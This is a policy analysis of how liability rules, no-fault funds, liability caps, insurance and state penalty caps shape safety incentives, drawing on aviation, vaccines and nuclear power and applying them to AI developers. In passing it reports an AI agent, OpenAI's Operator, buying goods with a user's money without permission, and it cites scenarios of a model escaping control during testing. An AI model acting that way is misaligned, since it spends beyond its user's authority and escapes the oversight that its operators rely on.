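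Production rose after the law passed, and Cessna and Piper returned to the market. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that most measures of the industry's health had fallen before 1994 and improved afterwards. Aviation Week's *Product Liability Reform Credited With Industry Upturn* presented the report as proof that the law was the most significant factor in the recovery. FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover* also noted high aircraft prices, poor funding for airports and less interest in flying. The number of active pilots kept falling even as production rose, which suggests that lawsuits weren't the industry's only problem.

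The general economy could also explain the changes in aircraft production, which collapsed during a deep recession with very high interest rates and recovered during the boom of the 1990s. The implant study could compare implants with other medical devices, but the aircraft production figures have no such comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the economy.

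It is also unclear why lawsuits over old planes would have stopped companies from making new ones. If a plane built in 1950 crashed in 1990, its manufacturer owed the same damages whether or not it was still building planes. The decision to build another should have depended on the expected liability for that new plane, most of which the 1994 law left in place. Old liabilities could still matter if they threatened to bankrupt the company or if insurers raised premiums on new planes to cover them.

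Politics may also explain part of the restart. The encyclopedia-style article *General Aviation Revitalization Act* says Cessna had promised to make propeller planes again if Congress passed a satisfactory law. It also says average aircraft prices kept rising after the law passed, contrary to one of the law's implied goals. Liability probably accounts for a substantial part of the industry's decline, but nobody has shown convincingly that it accounts for most of it.

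### Safer flights after victims lost the right to sue

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that planes had fewer accidents once nobody could sue the manufacturer. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss, and here it would affect pilots and owners.

The study uses the 18-year limit. Two planes of the same model could differ in legal status because one was a few years older. Their manufacturer had settled the design long before, so it couldn't respond to the law by making either plane less safe. Any sudden change in accidents at 18 years should therefore come mainly from how people flew and maintained the planes.

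Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 of more than 210,000 aircraft and followed them from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they took half of the sample from planes that had crashed at least once, then corrected for this in the analysis. They allowed for each plane's age, model, year of manufacture and type of owner. When the law came into force in 1994, it removed protection from the owners of about 70% of the planes at once, and these planes' accident rate fell by about 11%, from roughly 74 to 66 accidents a year per 10,000 planes. Another test, using planes that turned 18 after 1994, gave almost the same result. An imaginary law dated 1987 had no effect, so the drop isn't simply a result of planes turning 18.

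The version published in 2012 gives a slightly higher estimate, 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). A stricter comparison in the earlier version, using only planes aged 17 and 19, showed a fall of about 15%, but this wasn't statistically significant.

Pilots' own care could produce this result. In Helland and Tabarrok's model, a pilot adds precautions until the cost of a little more care equals

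(1 − s) × L × the resulting fall in the probability of an accident

where L is the loss from an accident and s is the share of it that the manufacturer would pay. Suppose that an extra inspection costs $300 and lowers the chance of a $200,000 loss by 0.2 percentage points. The inspection is worth $400. If the manufacturer would cover half of the loss, the pilot gains only $200 from the inspection and skips it. If the manufacturer would cover nothing, the pilot gains the full $400 and pays for it.

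Pilots and owners seem to have changed their behaviour. Owners retired old planes sooner, and the share of flying done at night, when crashes are more often fatal, dropped by about two-thirds. The drop in night flying seems too large to take literally, since the survey covers only two years after the law. Precautions were harder to measure, because the records describe them only for planes that crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at crashes that the FAA had blamed entirely on the weather, which careful and careless pilots should suffer at more similar rates. In these crashes, planes no longer covered by product liability were 14.5% more likely to have had an inspection in the past year. Their crews were also more likely to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans.

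The law's large effect is still a little surprising, because pilots already risk their lives and only about a third of accidents led to a lawsuit even before 1994. Mechanics might explain some of the improvement, since they may have done better inspections if they feared lawsuits more after 1994. AVweb's *GARA: A Status Report* says that the law moved a considerable share of liability to other businesses in the industry, whereas Helland and Tabarrok thought victims were unlikely to recover their losses from anyone else. Insurers could also have demanded more from owners once they could no longer recover money from a manufacturer.

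The law's effect on deaths is uncertain. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that it prevented about 58 deaths a year, but the estimate assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as other accidents. In their 2008 analysis, they found a fall only in minor accidents. Marginal Revolution reports that in the published version, major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure also fell.

The study also provides little evidence about whether manufacturers would design a safer plane under greater liability, because it deliberately holds the design constant. A company designing a plane in 1995 knew that its liability would end in 2013, which could have weakened its interest in parts that last 30 years.

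Nelson and Drews describe another way liability might have made flying more dangerous, by raising the price of new planes so that people kept flying old ones or built their own from kits. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Liability would be responsible for only part of that increase if it caused only some of the fall in sales. The mechanism is plausible, and it could apply to AI if a penalty on new models led people to keep using older, less safe ones.

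Pilots train for their role, know the risks and decide when to fly. A programmer who uses an AI coding tool is in a fairly similar position, and might test its code more carefully if nobody else would pay for mistakes. A person depicted in a fake nude can't take a comparable precaution. For such victims, ending the developer's liability would remove a reason for the developer to take care without giving anyone else a better one.

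### Research, safety work and new products

Liability can encourage innovation as well as discourage it. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that among American manufacturing firms in the early 1980s, higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate levels, but with less of both at very high levels. For the average firm, liability raised research spending relative to the firm's size by 15%, for example from $100 million to $115 million. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to make their products safer.

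This resembles the hypothetical image developer, which spent more on care as the penalty rose and then withdrew the feature. But Viscusi and Moore compared different firms instead of following a change in the law. Firms that invent a lot may pay more for liability insurance because insurers distrust new products, which would produce a similar correlation even if liability had no effect on research. A legislature also can't use their turning point to determine which penalty would be too high for an AI company.

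Even so, research can continue while a company delays its products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 large medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass lawsuits. In ordinary years, the sued companies had about a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in the affected category. During the lawsuits, which lasted seven years on average, this chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Rivals in the same category also introduced fewer devices, but the fall was about half as large. The sued companies' other product categories showed no such decline, and their new products in the affected category returned to normal around two years after the lawsuits ended.

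Meanwhile, the companies that were sued patented at least as much as before, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems later reported with their new devices. This suggests the devices were safer, but doesn't prove it without figures on how often doctors used them. The lawsuits seem to have encouraged safety research while delaying the products that would use it. One likely reason for the delay is that a victim's lawyers can present a redesign as evidence that the old version was defective.

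OpenAI and Character.AI, by contrast, repeatedly changed their chatbots while families were suing them. Software is much quicker to change than a pacemaker, and a dangerous chatbot left unchanged harms more people every month. But a developer might still be slower to announce a fix or less open about the reason for it.

The same study offers some evidence that disclosure leads to lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers report 5.8 million device problems to a database that the public couldn't see. Problems reported in the public database made lawsuits more likely, while additional problems in the hidden one had no effect. An AI developer that publishes its incidents could therefore expect more lawsuits than one that keeps them private. This is a good reason for a law to require reports from every developer instead of relying on voluntary reporting.

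Federal approval also had a large effect. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review were largely exempt from state-law claims. Lawsuits over these devices then fell compared with other risky devices, and the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer new products. The ruling worked somewhat like a safe harbour available only to companies whose devices had passed strict testing.

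Several of these studies are about "innovation", but they measure quite different things:

| Measure | What it can stand in for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Total investment in new products | Includes work that has nothing to do with safety |
| All patents | Invention | A company may patent a device and never sell it |
| Safety patents | Investment in care | Misses testing, training and other unpatented work |
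| Applications to sell new devices | Release decisions | Counts safe and dangerous products alike |
| Aircraft deliveries | Activity level | Responds strongly to the economy |
| Accidents | Harm | Depends on users' behaviour as well as the manufacturer's |

Applications to sell new devices are the closest match to an AI developer's decisions to release models or features, and safety patents are the closest match to its spending on safety. But AI developers rarely need a patent to improve a safety filter, so a study of AI would have to measure safety efforts directly, for example by testing how often successive models refuse dangerous requests.

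Accident counts need particular caution because they depend on usage as well as safety. If an image generator's harmful pictures fall from 400 a month to 200, its filter may have become twice as good, or half of its users may have left. Helland and Tabarrok's 11% figure is ambiguous in the same way because it measures accidents per plane, not per flight hour, and some of those planes were flying less.

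## Limits on damages in vaccines and nuclear power

Congress protected the makers of old aircraft from lawsuits without giving victims another source of compensation. For childhood vaccines and nuclear power, it limited what victims could claim from companies but did create another source. Both regimes raise the question of who makes a company careful once it no longer pays for all the harm it causes.

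### Lawsuits over childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that its whooping-cough component had caused permanent brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), parents filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

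The price of a vaccine dose rose from well under a dollar to more than $11 in 1986. LSU Law's *The Vaccine Compensation Act* says liability losses made vaccines unaffordable for poor patients and many health departments.

Later research found little evidence that DTP caused permanent brain damage, so the manufacturers were probably paying largely for harm their vaccine hadn't done, and more care would not have reduced what they paid by much. Vaccines also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of disease, and manufacturers can't charge those people. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability for AI, that developers would pay for harms without collecting all the benefits, is unusually strong for vaccines.

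### The no-fault fund

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund that pays people injured by a vaccine even if nobody was careless and the vaccine had no defect. They file a petition against the government instead of suing the manufacturer. As HRSA's *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains, the federal health department reviews the medical evidence, the Justice Department represents the health department, and the US Court of Federal Claims decides who gets paid and how much.

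American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* describes how the fund uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits to make causation easier to prove. If a listed injury appears within the listed time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the evidence points to another cause. For example, the table lists a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccine. Anyone with an injury outside the table has to prove causation.

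The fund pays medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable lawyers' fees. It pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Congress has left the $250,000 limit unchanged since 1986, and inflation has reduced its real value by about two-thirds. Medical expenses have no such limit, so a child who needs lifelong care can receive far more. Under the U.S. Code, an injured child's lost earnings after 18 depend on the average wage of private-sector workers outside farming, so the family doesn't have to guess what career the child would have had.

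A tax on vaccines finances the fund. The rate is $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot carries a tax of $2.25. The scheme covers a new vaccine only after federal health officials recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women and Congress taxes it.

People must apply to the fund first, but they can reject its award and sue the manufacturer. LSU Law considered this a major flaw in the Act because manufacturers still faced lawsuits. The Supreme Court removed most of the remaining risk in *Bruesewitz* by holding that the Act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Victims can still sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning.

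### Who makes vaccines safer?

The tax does very little to encourage care. Suppose that a vaccine seriously injures one person in every million doses, that each injury costs $2 million, and that the manufacturer could halve the risk by spending 50 cents more per dose. The change would prevent an average of $1 of harm per dose. A strictly liable manufacturer would make the change, but one that pays only a flat tax would have no financial reason to, because it would owe the same amount either way.

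Congress first tried to set the tax on each vaccine according to its risk. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* gives the original rate as $4.56 for any vaccine with a whooping-cough component. But that rate applied to both the old DTP vaccine and DTaP, a newer version with fewer side effects, so a manufacturer that switched to the safer product paid the same tax. To reward care, the rate needed to depend on each product's safety record.

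With damages limited, safety depends mostly on regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each vaccine before sale, and the 1986 Act required doctors to report certain injuries afterwards. In *Bruesewitz*, the majority thought Congress had deliberately left vaccine design to the FDA and the fund. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, replied that the FDA doesn't make manufacturers keep improving an approved vaccine, so nobody would ensure that they adopted safer designs.

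The historical evidence supports both sides. Japan began using the newer whooping-cough vaccine in 1981, but the United States didn't approve it for infants until 1996. The delay fits Sotomayor's worry, although American manufacturers faced many lawsuits during its first several years. Reporting worked much better for the first rotavirus vaccine. After doctors reported cases of bowel obstruction in infants, the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999, about a year after its approval.

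The evidence on supply is also mixed. Manufacturers have introduced many new childhood vaccines since 1986. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 protection from lawsuits, and found that clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. The other two policies increased demand, so the rise can't all be attributed to the lawsuit protection. Limiting damages probably stopped manufacturers from leaving the market, but each vaccine still has few manufacturers, and in 2001 and 2002 the country again ran short of several vaccines.

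### A fund for injuries from AI

Chatbots, like vaccines, have many users who each run a small risk. Haykel lists three ways to deal with harm from AI agents: liability, immunity in exchange for safety measures, and no-fault funds. A fund would be most useful for losses too small to justify a lawsuit. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A levy of $1 a year on each of 100 million users would raise $100 million a year, enough to refund about 3 million losses of that size or to pay 400 awards of $250,000.

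Writing the injury table would be much harder. A vaccine stays the same for years, and doctors know roughly which injuries it can cause and how soon. A developer may change its chatbot every month, and a user's depression or financial loss often has several possible causes. The table might cover an agent's unauthorised purchases, which leave clear records, but it would be hard to justify including a presumption that a chatbot caused every suicide within a week of a conversation. Families like the Raines would probably still have to prove causation.

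The larger problem is that the United States has no approval process for AI models comparable to the one for vaccines, where the FDA was already deciding which products companies could sell before Congress limited the lawsuits. A fund that replaced liability with a flat levy would compensate some victims faster, but it would remove a reason for developers to prevent injuries. Raising each developer's levy with the number of successful claims against it would restore part of that incentive. This would work much like strict liability with standard amounts of damages, and a developer would still gain by making claims harder to prove.

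The case for protecting companies is also weaker for AI than for vaccines. Governments strongly encourage parents to vaccinate children, partly for other people's benefit, so it seems fair for the public to pay when a vaccine injures a child. This argument applies less to chatbots, because few people use them to protect others.

### How Price-Anderson divides the cost of an accident

Each vaccine injury costs little enough for a fund to pay, but a nuclear accident could cost more than any power company owns. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the nuclear industry can owe the public in total for an accident. Congress wanted to encourage private investment, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

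The Act also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. Reactor owners must accept all liability for damage to the public, so victims don't have to work out which supplier or contractor was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owners must give up most of their legal defences. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so victims depend on this system.

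The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for large reactors. The owner must first buy the most liability insurance it can get, currently $500 million for each site. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialised underwriter, sells these policies for its member companies. It raised the limit from $450 million at the start of 2024, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC*.

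If an accident costs more than the first layer covers, the owners of all the large reactors share the next part of the bill equally. They pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens. Each then owes up to $158 million per reactor, which a 5% surcharge can raise to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers together provide about $16.3 billion.

A hypothetical accident at one reactor that does $90 billion of damage shows how little of the cost would fall on the company responsible.

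| Who pays | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurer | $0.5 billion | 0.6% |
| The owner, for the reactor that failed | $0.17 billion | 0.2% |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion | 17% |
| Taxpayers, if Congress agrees, or the victims | $73.7 billion | 82% |

A company that owned 20 reactors would pay more, about $3.3 billion, because it owes a share for each one.

The owners also don't have to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. This protects companies that didn't cause the accident from bankruptcy, but might make victims wait for compensation.

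No American accident has come close to exhausting even the first layer. Claims from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came to about $71 million. But Japan's Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage. The American limit for the three reactors involved would be $47.8 billion.

A nuclear plant's insurance requirement and liability can depend as much on the size of each reactor as on the danger the plant poses. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't belong to the shared layer. One proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance. Its total liability couldn't exceed $560 million, and the government would pay the difference. Legislatures that define powerful AI models by a technical threshold could create a similar gap for models below it.

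### Does the ceiling weaken care?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. A binding cap also removes the reward for extra care, as it did for the image developer. The industry would owe as much for the $90 billion accident as it would if better emergency equipment had cut the damage to $50 billion.

Nobody knows how large the subsidy is, because it depends on the probability of a very rare event. If a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing the accident in the table, which would leave $73.7 billion of damage unpaid, the subsidy is worth $737,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $7.4 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour earns around $400 million a year, so the subsidy would be between 0.2% and 2% of its revenue. These sums are modest, but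 investors in the 1950s faced full uncertainty about their size, and the nuclear industry still considers the limits essential for building new reactors.

The main reply to the critics is that licensing and inspection make owners careful. The NRC can order a dangerous plant to shut down, which would cost the same reactor about $1.2 million a day in revenue. A month's closure would cost far more than a year of expected damages, and the NRC can order it before anyone is hurt.

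Owners also risk losing their own plants in an accident. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what the public received in compensation. The risk of such losses gives an owner a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, but much less reason to limit how far the radiation spreads once the plant is beyond repair.

When plant owners share the damages from an accident, by contrast, a careful owner can still owe $165.9 million because of a careless one, so it has a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, the plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its members' plants. The grades affect what members pay to insure their own property. The operators may have cared more about the public turning against nuclear power than about their share of the damages, and the two motives are hard to separate.

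Inspection can fail too. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection, and early the next year workers found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Without a comparison group of reactors that faced unlimited liability, the good American safety record can't show whether the liability ceiling has made operators less careful.

The Price-Anderson Act more explicitly replaces contractors' liability for accidents with penalties for unsafe conduct at the Energy Department's own nuclear sites. The government pays the damages that its contractors owe, up to $16.6 billion. It can penalise contractors for breaking safety rules, although a non-profit contractor can't lose more than its management fee. Employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal charges.

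### When insurers improve safety

Insurance can make companies less careful because the insurer pays for some or all of the harm they cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers nevertheless make their customers safer than liability alone would. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

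Trout proposes two tests. First, something must be making companies too careless, such as limited assets, a race for customers or managers who ignore unlikely disasters. Second, the insurer must be able to correct this by inspecting the companies it insures, refusing to cover reckless ones, making companies pay part of each loss or charging safer ones less.

The second test is hard to meet. Suppose that a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, and that $100 million of extra testing would halve the chance. The testing would prevent an average of $250 million of harm. But if the developer is uninsured, it can lose only $50 billion, so the testing would save it an average of only $25 million and it wouldn't pay for it.

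If the law made the developer insure the whole $500 billion, and the insurer cut the premium by $250 million in return for the testing, the developer would do the testing. If the insurer couldn't tell good testing from bad and charged every developer the same, the developer would gain nothing from testing and have less reason to do it than before. Accurately priced insurance for only $20 billion wouldn't solve the problem either, because the testing would save $10 million in premiums and $25 million in the developer's own expected losses, much less than it costs.

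Trout cites research finding that compulsory insurance improved outcomes for environmental damage. Car insurers have also funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But other insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only on paper and hide information. Insurers make money by reducing claims, and a policyholder that hides its failures may produce fewer claims than one that fixes them.

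Trout thinks insurers can do the most about large, rare accidents that injure people other than customers, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. Market pressure does little to prevent such accidents, and managers easily treat a very small probability as zero. Insurers have more practice with these risks, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to be 99.5% sure of surviving a year.

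This is somewhat optimistic about AI, because insurers learn from past losses and nobody has records of AI disasters. Nuclear insurers also began with little data, but they could inspect physical plants whose basic design stayed the same for decades. An AI insurer would have to judge models that developers replace within months, and a model that passes laboratory tests might still fail in use.

Trout doesn't expect the market to solve this on its own, and recommends requiring a few large developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for and couldn't lose customers to a more lenient rival. Trout would also ban developers from relying solely on an insurer they own themselves, because this only moves the loss within the same corporate group.

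A mutual insurer would still be supervising the developers that own it. They could vote for lenient inspectors, especially if they all wanted to release a new model quickly. Each developer would also have a reason to object to lenient inspections, because it would help pay for the others' disasters. Independent directors and a government regulator with access to the inspection reports would make the insurer's supervision more credible.

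### Insurance for AI developers in late 2026

In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through the general and professional liability policies that ordinary businesses buy.

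Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Kenneally told Hinton (2026) that most companies haven't bought separate AI insurance and that many have lost AI cover without noticing. Kenneally would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but the other reports describe the same trend.

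These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. They can also affect developers, because a hospital or bank that loses its insurance cover may ask the developer to promise to pay its losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing discloses some promises of this kind with no upper limit, and that insurance didn't fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

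Anthropic warns in the same filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. But it does undermine any plan that relies on private insurers to pay for a disaster in full.

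Trout finds little sign that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, and they can pay for most injuries that courts have considered so far. But they could not pay for a $500 billion disaster. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount of coverage that insurers were willing to sell.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that businesses without cover will adopt AI more slowly, and wants the government to help build an insurance market. Exclusions also weaken incentives for safety, because an insurer that excludes AI from a policy has no reason to inspect the AI or reward precautions. Nuclear exclusions are just as widespread, but Congress gave reactor owners a specialised insurer and a shared pool to fall back on, and no such pool exists for AI.

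### A shared pool for AI disasters

An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act could make developers buy the available insurance and share the cost of a disaster that exceeds its coverage. Each developer would have to contribute much more than the Act requires per reactor, because only a handful of companies train the most powerful models. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the roughly $15 billion pledged for 95 reactors.

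The advantage of a small pool is that each developer would pay a fifth of the shared cost of its own disaster instead of about a hundredth. Each would also lose more if a reckless rival caused one. But nuclear operators could share safety lessons fairly freely because most of them weren't competing for the same customers. AI developers are competitors and would hesitate to let a rival examine an unreleased model, so an independent inspector would have to do it.

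AI developers might not need a ceiling on total liability. The image developer kept its feature when its expected penalties matched the harm, and the leading AI companies have raised large sums without a promise from Congress to limit their damages. If investors began to leave useful projects because of the risk of an unlikely catastrophe, Congress could offer a ceiling for that kind of accident alone, and only to developers that accepted licensing and inspection. It could keep ordinary damages for smaller injuries and, as it did for the Energy Department's contractors, add penalties for breaking safety rules.

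## Penalty caps in American frontier AI laws

Three American states have passed laws that penalise AI developers for breaking safety rules, even if nobody gets hurt. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. All three cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is very little for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

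The laws deal with catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

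Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the thresholds in the three laws as materially identical.

### What triggers a penalty

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. In California, it owes a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about these matters, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists the same four failures. Illinois also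 requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit in 2028 |
| First violation | Up to $1m | Up to $1m | Up to $1m |
| Later violations | Up to $1m | Up to $3m | Up to $3m |
| Who seeks the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
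| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

None of these penalties is based on the harm a model does. A developer that published its documents, told the truth, followed its framework and reported the incident on time would owe nothing under these laws, even if its model helped someone kill 60 people. Publishing a document late could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million although nobody was hurt, but a court should order much less for a short delay because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

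California's law requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report on each model and to report incidents, but its penalty section covers only large frontier developers.

The $1 million limit applies to each violation, and the statutes don't limit the total. California's law doesn't define "violation", and neither does New York's penalty section. Even so, the totals are likely to stay small, because most violations concern documents and promises, and a developer has far fewer of those than conversations with users. For example, a developer might owe the state ten documents in a year: five model reports, four summaries of risks from internal use, and one framework. If it produced none of them, its penalties would total at most $10 million at California's rate and $28 million at New York's.

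### How the maximum fell

California's first attempt, SB 1047, tied the penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) capped the penalty at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill covered only models whose computing power cost more than $100 million, so the caps would have been more than $10 million and $30 million.

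This formula raised the maximum penalty automatically as developers trained more expensive models. But training cost is a poor measure of a model's danger. If better methods had let a developer train an equally dangerous model at half the cost, the maximum penalty would also have halved.

SB 1047 came closer to penalising harm than the later laws did. According to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047's penalties applied when a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest models and applied strict standards to them even when people used them for basic tasks. He did not object that the penalties were too high, and he still wanted "severe consequences for bad actors".

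SB 53 was the narrower bill that followed. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from July 2025, shows a version with several levels of penalty:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that put nobody in serious danger, with 30 days to correct a first one;
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both;
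- up to $1 million for a first violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and up to $10 million for later ones.

By September the sponsors had replaced these levels with a single maximum of $1 million. The committee explained that the sponsors had narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, including several business groups. The change cut the highest penalty by 90% but multiplied the maximum for innocently filing a document late by 100. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups then complained of a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

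Their complaint has some merit, since the July version dealt better with honest mistakes and kept a much larger penalty for a developer that knowingly put people in danger. The final law handles both cases worse, unless the attorney general and the courts use their discretion well.

New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The enacted version lowered these to $1 million and $3 million, and Illinois adopted the same two figures. California's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million.

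### How much $3 million matters

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its stock-market filing. At that rate, it takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. A company that only just meets the laws' threshold of $500 million a year takes about two days. A fixed maximum therefore matters least to the largest developers. European fines avoid this problem because they are tied to revenue.

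Whether a penalty deters a developer, though, depends on how it compares with what the developer saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a required report costs $50,000 in staff time to prepare. If the developer could be fined $1 million for not preparing it, the report is worth preparing when the developer sees more than a 5% chance of having to pay. The maximum penalty is therefore probably high enough for ordinary paperwork, as long as someone checks that developers comply.

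A $3 million penalty is much too low if compliance delays a release. Suppose a developer's framework requires a week of testing and the new model will earn $5 million a day in profit. Skipping the test is worth $35 million, so the developer wouldn't wait even if the penalty were certain. It would treat the penalty as a fee, as the hypothetical image developer did under a low cap.

Raising the maximum penalty might not solve this, because developers write the frameworks themselves. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't set standards for them. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If breaking a promise could lead to a $100 million penalty, a developer's lawyers might replace "we will test every model before release" with "we will test models where appropriate". A high penalty would work better if a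 regulator decided the minimum that developers must promise.

Developers have not strongly opposed these penalties. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic also supported SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what several leading companies already did and stop competition from pushing them to disclose less. If that is right, SB 53's main effect may be to stop companies from abandoning existing precautions, which requires a smaller penalty than getting them to adopt expensive new ones.

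Besides deterring violations, SB 53 is meant to give governments more evidence about AI risks so that they can write better policies later (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). A penalty that led lawyers to remove the useful information from developers' reports would deprive governments of this evidence.

### What else a violation can cost

The fine may be the smallest part of a developer's losses. A legal defence can be expensive even when it succeeds, as DuPont found in lawsuits over implants. An investigation by an attorney general could cost more than $1 million in lawyers' fees and staff time, even without a penalty.

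A developer can lose customers if a violation is publicized, but outsiders have to notice the violation first. Anyone can compare a published framework with a published model report. However, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals about incidents. Outsiders would therefore find it much harder to notice that a developer had failed to report an incident.

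Employees and auditors can help expose violations. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations, and lets courts award legal fees to those who successfully sue over retaliation. In Illinois, the auditor will see unredacted documents, and the attorney general will receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report. If an audit raised the chance of a $1 million penalty from 10% to 80%, the expected penalty would rise from $100,000 to $800,000 without any change to the maximum.

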